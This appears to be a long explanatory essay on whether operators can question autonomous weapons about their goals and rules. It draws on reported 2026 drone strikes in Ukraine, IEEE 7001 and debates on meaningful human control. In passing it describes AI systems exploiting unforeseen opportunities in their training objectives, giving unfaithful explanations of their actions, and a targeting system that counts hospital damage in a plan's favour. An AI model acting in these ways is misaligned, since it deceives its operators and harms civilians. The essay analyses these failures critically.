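# Whether operators can question autonomous weapons about their goals, rules and constraints

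## Autonomous weapons, their operators and human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. People still design it, decide where to send it and switch it on, but they don't choose which vehicle, building or person it strikes, or when. Operators therefore have good reason to want to know beforehand what the weapon's goals are, which rules constrain it, and what it would do if, for example, a bus drove into the area. Whether they can find this out by asking the weapon depends on how much contact they have with it after launch and what kind of software it runs, both of which vary widely.

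### What counts as autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. According to Outlook India, such a weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as signs of a target. The person who activates the weapon may know the profile but not which object will match it, or when.

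The United States Department of Defense also defines these weapons by what they do after activation. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, requiring that the system understand a person's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The functional definition, by contrast, is too broad. It covers Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars, and arguably even landmines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow reserves the term for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. Questioning a weapon is useful mainly when it meets Sparrow's definition.

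People often call two other kinds of system autonomous weapons. A person controls a remotely piloted drone and picks its target, even if software helps with the flying or marks objects on the screen. Software that recommends targets sorts through images and data and leaves the decision to people. Israel's military describes its own data-processing tools this way, saying that analysts identify targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

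Most of the "AI drones" in the war in Ukraine have so far fallen just short of being autonomous in the sense used here. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the final stretch of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target the operator has chosen and steers itself in. A drone that navigates by camera when jamming blocks satellite navigation is not autonomous in this sense either, as long as a person picked its target.

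### The loop, the operator and the commander

Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking. With a human in the loop, the weapon doesn't fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in after the weapon is activated. Only the last two fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

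The labels are useful but imprecise. According to Outlook India, they are not agreed legal categories, and the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can intervene before the strike. For example, a supervisor who has two seconds to press a stop button over a failing radio link is nominally on the loop but has little real control.

The operator is the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon. The commander is the person who authorises its use. One person may well do both jobs in a small drone crew, but the commander needs answers before agreeing to an attack, while the operator may need them during one. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds the developer, the engineers who trained the software and the authority that certified it to the people among whom responsibility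 can get lost. They also matter here because only they know the answers to much of what an operator might want to ask.

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand and influence a weapon enough to decide on its attacks and answer for them. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, popularised the phrase in a series of papers, circulated from 2013, which argued that international law should require such control over each individual attack. Many governments that had no interest in a ban on autonomous weapons readily took up the idea. It requires no technical knowledge, it lets diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what a machine's autonomy is, and it is vague enough for states with opposed positions to endorse. Because it is vague, even its supporters disagree about what makes control "meaningful", and therefore about whether it requires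 that operators be able to question a weapon at all.

### What may decide inside the weapon

Suppose a force wants a drone to search a marked area for an enemy radar, destroy it, keep away from a hospital on the northern edge, and return if it finds nothing within an hour. Engineers could build the drone's decision-making system in at least five ways, which differ in how much of these instructions is written down.

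Programmers could write the rules by hand as conditions and actions, such as "if the signal falls in this frequency band and the position lies inside this boundary, attack." Anyone with access to the code can then read every rule. But the code may contain only the steps and not their purpose, even though the programmer knew it was to blind the enemy's air defence. Even with a full list of rules, a reader can't tell what will happen in a crowded, unpredictable place, because the surroundings affect which conditions are met.

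A planner starts from the goal. Its engineers give it a description of that goal ("radar destroyed"), a list of possible actions with their effects, and the constraints, which are limits that every plan must respect, such as the hospital and the one-hour window. The program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal within those limits. The system explicitly represents the goal, the constraints, and the subgoals, which are intermediate aims found during the search, such as approaching from the south to stay out of the radar's view.

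Engineers train an image classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its numerical weights until it assigns the right labels to new ones. People can read the list of labels but not the classifier's criteria for calling something a "radar", which are spread across the weights and may not match a person's. The classifier has no goal of its own. Ordinary code around it turns a label into an attack, and any rule about hospitals has to go into that code. People can try to fool a classifier by changing how an object looks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes plastic sheeting that defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have propped at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition.

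In a learned policy, training also determines which action the weapon takes in each situation. Engineers commonly train the policy by scoring many simulated missions, with points for a destroyed radar and a heavy penalty for a hit on the hospital. The goal and the rule were written into a scoring formula on the developer's computers, but the weapon carries only the weights that the scoring produced. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, warns that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so even the formula is an imperfect guide to what the policy will do.

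The fifth possibility is a language-model agent, a program that is trained on large amounts of text, receives instructions in ordinary language, and issues commands to other software. Its goal and rules can be written in those instructions, where any officer could read them. But the commands come from a trained network, which isn't guaranteed to follow the instructions. This is also the only one of the five that would reply to a typed question without extra machinery, though the reply may not be true.

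In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group that was using its model Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The drones themselves were to carry a different, much smaller language model. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ для ударів по Україні* describes that model as choosing between attack, observation and return to base, and as able to order a detonation without human confirmation. Adevărul's *Anthropic a blocat o încercare rusă de dezvoltare* describes a somewhat smaller role, in which the model decides what to do next after a first engagement. The demonstrations that Adevărul describes took place in simulation, and Anthropic found no direct link to the Russian armed forces. The case is evidence that some engineers want to build such drones, but only weak evidence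 that any are in use.

Real weapons will usually mix these parts, so a single drone may have a readable boundary, a partly readable list of targets and an unreadable representation of what a target looks like. Weapons also differ in whether they change after deployment. According to Homeland Security News Wire, most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop, while "continual learning" systems keep updating. If a weapon keeps updating, an answer that engineers checked in the laboratory could go out of date.

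### Two recent cases

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), attributes the claim to one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. He is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Ten quadcopters took part. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the crew launched the drones towards the battlefield, then switched them into an onboard mode in which they searched a defined area and attacked the targets they found. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy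 as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." There was also no video, and his company has not repeated the trial.

All this relies on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones. The accounts differ slightly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz places the test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, with at least two soldiers dead. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a town just to the west, around the middle of 2024, and adds "if confirmed". Smith writes "if accurate". That caution seems right. If Kokhanovskyy's description holds, the weapon's rules were very short. He said that everything the drones found in the area would be dead, and the only limit he mentioned was the area's boundary.

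The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded beside a filling station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, and nearly every other account draws on it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators told the newspaper that no human had steered the drone at the end of its flight.

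Their reasons are not equally strong. The drones had cameras but no antenna for an operator, and the group of about six that flew that day sent out no radio signals. This shows that nobody was flying them by remote control, but not that they selected targets. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* observes, a drone without an antenna could simply follow a pre-programmed route. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the make from photographs, but such a computer could be used for navigation alone, and the module held terrain images for that purpose. The code bears more directly on target selection. The module had no encryption, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

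The central finding depends on one side's reading of the software. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza notes that the remains of the drone used in the deadly strike do not appear in the article. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. Rzeczpospolita includes her condition, but Tom's Hardware omits it.

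Accounts differ more on how much people directed the attack. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), on the news site Semafor, uses the strongest label, and Meduza opens by calling the drone "guided entirely" by AI. Meduza later explains that an operator is thought to program such a drone to fly to a specific place, such as a filling station, where it picks the exact object itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and Tom's Hardware agree that people sent this drone to this station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed it to destroy the propane tanks there. Most likely, people chose the station and, in training or before the flight, the classes of object to attack, while software chose the individual object. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon, though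 one with much less freedom than a machine that searches a whole city for victims.

The deaths resulted from a crash, not from the drone's choice of target, although the title of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, mentions the two together. The drone was approaching propane tanks when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If an operator had asked the drone what its target was, a true answer would have identified the tanks but given no warning of the danger to those people.

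Nobody could have questioned these drones in flight, however good their software, because the Molniya had no link and Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters had none after the switch. Armies have practical reasons to do without a link, since jamming cuts radio links anyway and a drone that sends no radio signal is harder to detect. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that, after an earlier Molniya was found with only a camera and a computer on board, the Ukrainian defence ministry adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that drone detectors no longer keep people safe. The conditions that make autonomy useful therefore often prevent operators from questioning the weapon.

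A drone that flies without contact can be examined only before launch, when someone loads the course, terrain images and object classes, or after the attack, if someone recovers the wreckage. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that no one can verify what such a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. Investigators did read from the Zaporizhzhia module what the drone would attack, which counts against the claim about targets. But they cannot learn from a list of object classes what the camera saw in the last seconds.

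## What it means to question a weapon

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to read the drone's code to learn what it would attack, and by then people had died. An operator could read the code before a launch, but few have the access, training or time. It would help if they could ask the weapon what it would attack.

A weapon is interrogable if its users can ask about its goals, rules and likely actions and get true, usable answers that they understand in time. An operator might ask by typing a question, choosing one from a menu, or placing a bus on a digital map and watching what happens to the planned route. The answer could come from the weapon itself or from a copy of its software on a laptop, provided the copy has the same version, settings and inputs.

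### Terms that overlap with interrogability

Researchers and governments use several words for understanding machines, and they use them inconsistently. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) observes that many writers treat "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms, while others distinguish them. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) points out that in the military debate, some governments take transparency to mean that states disclose how their systems work and how they test them, while others take it to mean that a military's own commanders understand its systems. On any reasonable definition, a weapon could have one of these properties and its operator could still be unable to question it.

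Transparency is the broadest of them. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, drafted a standard that defines it as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) write in *IEEE P7001* that this information may come from the designers as well as from the system. If a manufacturer gives an army the full source code, training data and test results for a drone, the drone is transparent to the army's engineers. But the soldier who launches it has only a few thousand pages of documentation and cannot ask the drone anything.

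Rosenfeld and Richardson cite a definition of interpretability that requires a user to be able to study and understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. A sentry gun could meet this definition if it decided whether to fire using a small decision tree that branches on an object's speed, size and direction. Anyone could trace a sensor reading through the branches. But the tree contains no record of its purpose, so nobody could learn from the gun why its designers chose a particular speed threshold.

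Rosenfeld and Richardson define explainability as the user's ability to understand the system's logic, and the IEEE draft uses the term to mean, roughly, transparency that non-experts can use. A drone has some explainability if it shows the operator which parts of an image led to the label "radar". But if that is all it offers, the operator still can't ask which places it will avoid or what it would do if it lost its satellite signal.

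In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that an AI system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. A learned policy that spared a hospital in each of 500 test flights is predictable, at least under the test conditions, but it isn't understandable if no one can say why it spared the hospital. Holland Michel also asks what level of each property a given use of a weapon requires, and how anyone could assure it. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, it wasn't clear at the time what part the two properties play in complying with existing law. Interrogability is one way of getting both. True answers to what-if questions help an operator predict what a weapon will do, and true answers to why-questions help them understand it, though testing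 can also make prediction possible without any questions.

Traceability concerns past events. If a drone records its sensor readings, commands and movements, investigators who recover the recorder can reconstruct an attack, but the recording doesn't help the operator beforehand. Investigators may also not learn why the attack happened as it did. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed what had gone wrong but not why.

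### The questions an operator might ask

Take again the drone that hunts for an enemy radar near a hospital. Its operator might have six kinds of question.

| Question | Example | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Is the drone searching, approaching or attacking? | A record of the current step |
| What for? | What does flying round to the south achieve? | A link from each step to the goal it serves |
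| Why this rather than that? | Why the radar on the truck and not the one on the mast? | The alternatives and how they compared |
| What would you do if …? | What happens if a bus drives into the area? | A way to run the decision software on an invented situation |
| What would you refuse? | Would the drone attack a radar on the hospital roof? | Rules and constraints in readable form |
| How sure are you, and on what data? | How well does the object match the target profile, and which sensor detected it? | An estimate of the chance of error and a record of the inputs |

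*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) gives a longer list of questions, as part of a form for recording what a system can explain. A user can ask whether something happened, why, why not, and why this rather than that. The same four questions apply to the future, so a planner that has selected an approach from the south could explain that choice before the drone gets there. The hypothetical questions include "How to be?", which asks what would have to change to produce a different outcome, such as the drone calling off the attack. Another, "How to still be?", asks what could change without affecting the outcome. An operator could use it to find out, before any crowd appears, whether the drone would still attack the truck with a crowd standing round it.

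Their form does not include the question "What would you refuse?" Researchers call this a global question because it covers a whole class of orders, while a local question concerns one particular decision. Operators can also find answers to global questions in a good manual, though those answers will be more general.

A why-question can be ambiguous. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers a question comparing two or more possibilities, even if the question leaves the comparison unstated. An operator who asks why the drone attacked the truck may want to know why it attacked this truck and not the one beside it, why it attacked when it did and not ten minutes later, or why it attacked at all. The true answers might be that only this truck was transmitting, that the hour was nearly up, and that the signal was strong enough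 to match the target profile. If the software picks the wrong comparison, its answer can be true without telling the operator what they wanted to know.

"What for?" poses a different difficulty because it can be asked again after every answer. The drone flies south to stay out of the radar's view, stays out of view to get close, and gets close to destroy the radar. The reason for destroying the radar may be known only to the commander.

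A confidence figure of 95% usually applies to one narrow claim, such as that the object is a radar, and not to whether the attack will succeed or harm nobody. Sometimes the raw data is a better answer than the number. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a neural network that scores how alike two pictures are. Most people can't understand how it arrives at the score, but they can compare the two pictures themselves. A drone with a working link could likewise send its operator the image it had matched.

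### Five conditions for a real answer

Engineers can easily make a machine reply to a question, but the reply is a real answer only if five conditions hold. The system must contain the relevant goal or rule in readable form, and the operator must be able to ask about it in their own terms. The answer must be faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the behaviour. The operator must understand the answer in time, and the answer must be able to change what happens. Each condition can fail while the other four hold.

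Suppose the radar-hunting drone runs on a learned policy, and the operator asks which rule keeps it away from the hospital. A faithful answer would be that it has no such rule, only a tendency acquired in training. The operator understands this answer with plenty of time to cancel the launch, but still doesn't know what the drone will do near the hospital.

Suppose the drone's planner stores the hospital as an exclusion zone with the code EZ-14. It never routes the drone through EZ-14, and it reports accurately on any zone whose code the operator enters. But the operator knows the place only as a hospital and has no list that matches codes to buildings, so the operator has no way to ask about the rule.

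An unfaithful answer is more dangerous than either of these, because nothing about it looks wrong. If the drone turned back because its battery was low, but a language model on the ground station says it turned back because there were people near the target, the operator may trust the drone to spare people on the next flight, when the battery is full. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "justification" to mean an argument that a decision was correct, without any information about how the system reached it. A justification can therefore be persuasive without being faithful. Winikoff and colleagues warn that a system that invents its explanations could be worse than one that gives none.

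They describe two ways to produce answers. The software can generate them directly from the module that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did, in which case there is good reason to believe them. Or engineers can build a second, simpler model that imitates the original and explain that one instead. They then have to test whether the two agree, for instance by changing the alleged reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In the battery example, they would rerun the flight in simulation without the people. If the drone still turned back, the explanation would be false. Marijan reports that some scholars regard much of what such methods provide as "ersatz understanding", because the simpler model only approximates what happens inside the original.

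An operator may learn nothing from an answer, even a perfectly faithful one. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish faithfulness from explicitness. They write *L* for the machine-learning algorithm, *I* for the representation of its logic that the user receives, and *E* for the explanation, which is the understanding the user forms from *I*. Faithfulness is how closely *I* matches *L*. Explicitness is how readily the intended user understands *I*, and it varies from one user to the next. A true list of forty planned steps has high faithfulness, and an engineer at a desk could make good use of it, but an operator with six seconds left before the strike could not.

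Finally, the drone might send a short, true and clear message that it is about to attack a truck parked outside a school, but over a link that can't carry commands back. The operator would know what was going to happen but couldn't prevent it. The same message sent before launch would have met the last condition, because the operator could have redrawn the search area or left the drone on the ground.

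Engineers can check the first three conditions in a laboratory. The last two depend heavily on the mission, so the same drone may be interrogable on a training range but not at the front. The conditions may also be met for some questions but not others. If a drone has a hand-written boundary and a trained classifier, an operator could get a real answer about where it will fly but not about why it classifies a given object as a radar.

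### The user levels of IEEE 7001

IEEE (2022) published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022. It covers all autonomous systems, including those that can cause physical harm, and lets developers decide how to build the features it requires. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the draft, believe it was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. It sets a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These are the draft's levels for users, as Winfield and colleagues abbreviate them for robots.

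| Level | What the draft requires for users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

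Winikoff and colleagues summarised the scale four years later, describing level 5 as a "continuous explanation" that adapts to the user's information needs and context.

Only levels 3 and 4 require the robot to answer questions about its own conduct, and for a weapon, level 4 is much more useful. At level 3, an operator can ask "Why did you just do that?" If the action was a strike, the answer comes too late to prevent it, though it may affect the next launch. At level 4, the operator can ask "What would you do if?" beforehand. No level in the table requires a weapon to explain what it is about to do, which Winikoff and colleagues' future-looking questions would cover. The draft's user levels also aren't cumulative, so a weapon could reach level 4 without being able to explain anything it had done.

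The draft tests whether each function is demonstrably present. Its general definition of transparency rules out false or deceptive information and requires a form meaningful to the user, which partly covers faithfulness and understanding. But the user levels don't specify how quickly the answer must arrive or whether the user must be able to act on it. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today a developer could attach a language model to a drone and get a fluent reply to either question, so the presence of the function is weaker evidence than it was then.

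A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a drone with a decent manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that calling such a system "compliant" without giving its level for every group would be misleading. They say an ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a system needs, and they expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones. In one of their worked examples, a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals omits levels 3 and 4 because the machine has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a weapon that searches a wide area for targets by itself.

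### Maoz's munitions store

A hypothetical case from the neuroscientist Uri Maoz is a hard test for such questioning. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Maoz (2026) describes a system that picks a munitions store as its target and predicts a 92% chance of success. The person approving the strike sees a military target and a high number. But the prediction depends on damage to a nearby hospital, perhaps because fire crews would rush there and leave the store to burn. The system isn't an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because a person approves the strike. But the same calculation could run inside one, and whoever activated it would have even less chance to notice the hospital's role.

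Even if an autonomous weapon answers every question faithfully, several obvious questions would not reveal that its plan to attack a munitions store would also damage a hospital. If the operator asks about its target, purpose and chance of success, it would answer that it is attacking the store to destroy munitions and is 92% sure of success. If the operator asks what it would refuse to do, it may answer that it would never attack a hospital. That answer is true because the hospital isn't the target. It is also the most misleading answer, because a rule against targeting hospitals doesn't prohibit plans that damage them.

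Asking "What for?" might work, depending on how the system represents the damage. If a planner adopted the damage as a subgoal to keep the fire crews busy, the operator would find it by asking about each step in turn. If the damage is just a side effect that happens to raise the predicted success, even a complete list of goals and subgoals would not include it.

Asking why the system chose this store rather than another is more likely to expose the problem. If a similar store across town has no hospital beside it and a predicted success of only 70%, a faithful comparison would have to mention the hospital. The operator learns nothing if both stores are near hospitals, or if there was only one store to choose from. Asking what the 92% is based on should also work, as long as the answer includes every factor that matters, since a summary of the three largest might omit the hospital.

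The most direct test is to ask what would happen to the 92% estimate if the hospital took no damage. The operator has to ask about the estimate as well as the action, because the system might choose the same store even if its estimate were lower. The operator also has to suspect that the hospital matters, and one who did would probably have checked the map already.

Even without such a suspicion, an operator could ask more simply what damage the plan predicts to anything other than the target. The answer would reveal that the strike will hit the hospital, which may well be enough for the decision at hand. It wouldn't reveal that the system counts the damage in the plan's favour, which matters for later missions because such a system will tend to select targets next to hospitals.

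This assumes that the system has separate, readable estimates to report. If a trained network produces the 92% in one step, there may be no separate estimate for the hospital, and engineers would have to rely on approximations or rerun the network with altered inputs. In that case, Maoz's warning that people are "effectively flying blind" is close to the truth. According to a reply titled *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, he sees the real problem as an "intention gap" and the debate about keeping humans in the loop as a distraction from it.

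The operator's main problem in this case is not knowing what to ask, so it would help if the system raised the matter unprompted. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a six-level scale based on this ability. At level 1 users can only look up explanations, while at level 2 the system detects behaviour that calls for an explanation and provides one itself. For the munitions store, engineers could have the software recalculate every plan with the damage to each protected site set to zero, and alert the operator whenever the predicted success falls. This check would catch Maoz's case without anyone having to think of the hospital, but only if the hospital is on the list of protected sites.

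## Whether human control requires that a weapon can be questioned

An operator may never think of the question that would expose a plan like the one in Maoz's munitions case. It is a separate issue whether controlling a weapon requires being able to question it. Armies have for decades laid mines and fired homing missiles that they could not question, and few people would conclude that nobody controlled those weapons.

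The argument that some autonomous weapons are different has four premises:

1. People must keep enough control over attacks to decide on them lawfully and to answer for them.
2. They have that control only if someone can foresee and judge what the weapon will attack, and why.
3. When a weapon chooses its own means, its specifications and test results don't give anyone that foresight.
4. Questioning the weapon supplies the missing foresight.

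If all four are true, a weapon that chooses its own means must be open to questioning. The radar-hunting drone is such a weapon because its user specifies a result, a destroyed radar, and its software determines the route, the timing and which object counts as the radar. A missile that flies to coordinates a person typed in does not choose its own means.

### Control or judgment

The first premise has wide support. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite the ICRC's conclusion that states appear to agree broadly on keeping human control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The United States prefers a different phrase, and its policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by the philosopher Nathan Wood, 2026).

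A commander could exercise judgment once, before launch, and then lose all contact with the weapon, whereas "control" suggests an ability to step in later. But a commander who cannot correct a mistake after launch needs good information beforehand. If anything, then, the American wording strengthens the case for asking questions before launch.

People also disagree about the level at which humans must control the use of force. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, wants human control over each attack. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, because it would prohibit missile defences that have to fire faster than a person could approve, and perhaps a shell that scatters warheads over several targets. He points out that in the law of war an "attack" can be a larger coordinated operation. On that reading, the first premise requires less human control, but still enough for the argument,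 since somebody has to decide whether the operation goes ahead and be accountable for the result.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, raises the opposing concern that a machine might sometimes decide better than a person. Suppose a child walks into the target building after a missile has left the launcher. If the missile detected the child and aborted, it would prevent a death that no human could. This is a good reason to give a weapon more freedom, but a person still has to decide whether to do so, and can't decide sensibly without knowing when the weapon would abort.

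### Who has to understand the weapon

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a theory of what makes control meaningful. They observe that a person can be in the loop and still control very little, for instance if the whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. They therefore borrow "guidance control" from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold people responsible for actions that result from their own capacity to respond to reasons. They adapt it into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

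Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, illustrate the idea with a thermometer, which tracks temperature and not humidity because its mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A drone tracks its commander's reason for sparing hospitals if it turns away from both the field hospital on its map and one that opened yesterday.

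According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, tracing requires at least one person among the system's designers and users to properly understand, both morally and technically, how the system behaves, what it can do and what effects it may have. The thermometer would fail if its mercury moved at random, or if its user didn't know that mercury expands with heat.

Read literally, neither of the theory's conditions requires the operator to question the weapon, or even to understand it. A drone could track its commander's reasons perfectly even if nobody could ask it anything, and thorough tests might show that it did. Tracing requires that somebody understand the drone, but that person could be an engineer at the factory.

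In practice the operator can't leave everything to the engineer. Only the engineer knows how the drone's classifier works, and only the operator knows that a bus passes the target every day at noon. Someone has to combine what they know to foresee what will happen to the bus. A phone call to the engineer or a good manual might be enough. Questioning the weapon is another way, and perhaps the only one available to a crew at the front.

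Wood rejects the tracking condition. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is due to visit. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason for a warmer room, yet Wood controls it. If the colleague falls ill, it is because Wood forgot about him. Similarly, a person who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and uses that control criminally. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

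These examples count against tracking as a requirement on the machine, but they rely on something close to tracing. Wood is at fault for the cold room because he could have foreseen it. If he could not have known what temperature the thermostat would produce, it would make little sense to blame him for anything except using it.

A reply to Maoz, published in May 2026, makes a different objection to the demand for understanding. It argues that no serious reading of the law requires a naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile strike to understand the missile's guidance algorithm. The officer has to know how the missile performs, how it fails and which rules govern its use, and is accountable for the decision to fire it.

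That is right about cruise missiles, but people choose a Tomahawk's target, and the guidance algorithm affects only whether the missile gets there. Devitt compares such a weapon to an arrow with stabilisers, which corrects its own flight but still acts within the archer's intent. In an autonomous weapon, the code also selects the target. The officer still doesn't have to know how that code works, but does have to know what it will select and in which conditions it will go wrong. According to Devitt, a United Nations expert group took a similar view in 2018. Its report says operators should know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that these suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions.

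The second premise therefore holds for *what* the weapon will attack. Operators less often need to know *why* it will attack a target. They need the reason when a correct prediction about the target would leave out something the decision depends on, such as the damage to the hospital in Maoz's case, or when they have to guess how the weapon will behave in an untested situation.

### Limits set before launch

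Wood thinks people can get enough foresight without explanations by limiting what the weapon can do. Some limits are physical. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a large building, and a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Whoever deploys the weapon can also choose where and when it operates, set the target profile, require higher confidence before an attack, and load a list of markings it must never strike.

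Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Someone who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when tanks are still out but farm vehicles are not. The deployer can require all the sensors to detect a tank before the weapon attacks, or switch off the vibration sensor where the soil is too soft for tanks to shake it. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood believes control depends on people being in the policy loop.

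Wood calls a weapon that people use in this way "will-extending". He maintains that the soldier still controlled it even if it hits a bulldozer despite the precautions. He compares the soldier to a grenadier who throws a grenade into a house from which enemies are shooting, knowing that civilians might be inside. He worries more about software that recommends targets. It makes its suggestion before people have formed their own view, and they may simply defer to it. He calls the software "will-offloading" when they do.

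In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) had already questioned whether soldiers benefit from explanations. Missiles that home in on enemy radars have been in service for decades and mostly contain no AI. Their users need to know when the missiles work and when they don't, and they learn this in training. Once a more complex weapon has been launched without a communications link, nobody can read its explanations. Wood thinks explanations before launch don't help much either, because a list of every factor that might affect the weapon's choices would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out factors that matter.

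Wood sees dangers even when a person is supervising. Combat leaves little time to read an explanation, and the explanation can mislead. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heatmaps marked the parts of a dog's photograph that an image classifier had found relevant. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". He also fears that officers will treat explainability as a formality and give the weapon to people who barely know it. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after the ship's crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Wood attributes this to overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork between people and machines, and doubts that the software's opacity played any part.

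Much of this is convincing as a criticism of weapons that explain their reasoning unprompted, but less so as a criticism of weapons that people can question. Wood's discussion of predictability suggests why. Holland Michel had described a drone that maps unknown tunnels, whose users can't know what it will do because they don't know what it will find. Wood answers that the same is true of soldiers, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do given various inputs. An operator would learn this from true answers to what-if questions.

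The operator also doesn't need the endless list that Wood considers useless. If ten features of a scene, such as a bus, a crowd or smoke, can each be present or absent, they combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenes. Twenty features give more than a million, too many for testers to try or for anyone to read in a list. But an operator who knows the site might need answers for only a dozen scenes.

The operator could get those answers by running the drone's software on a simulated copy of the site. This is arguably a test, but testing and questioning are hard to tell apart here. Who picks the scene matters most for the third premise. Tests completed a year ago on a desert range give little foresight about how the drone will act in a town, but a test the operator runs on the morning of the launch may give a good deal.

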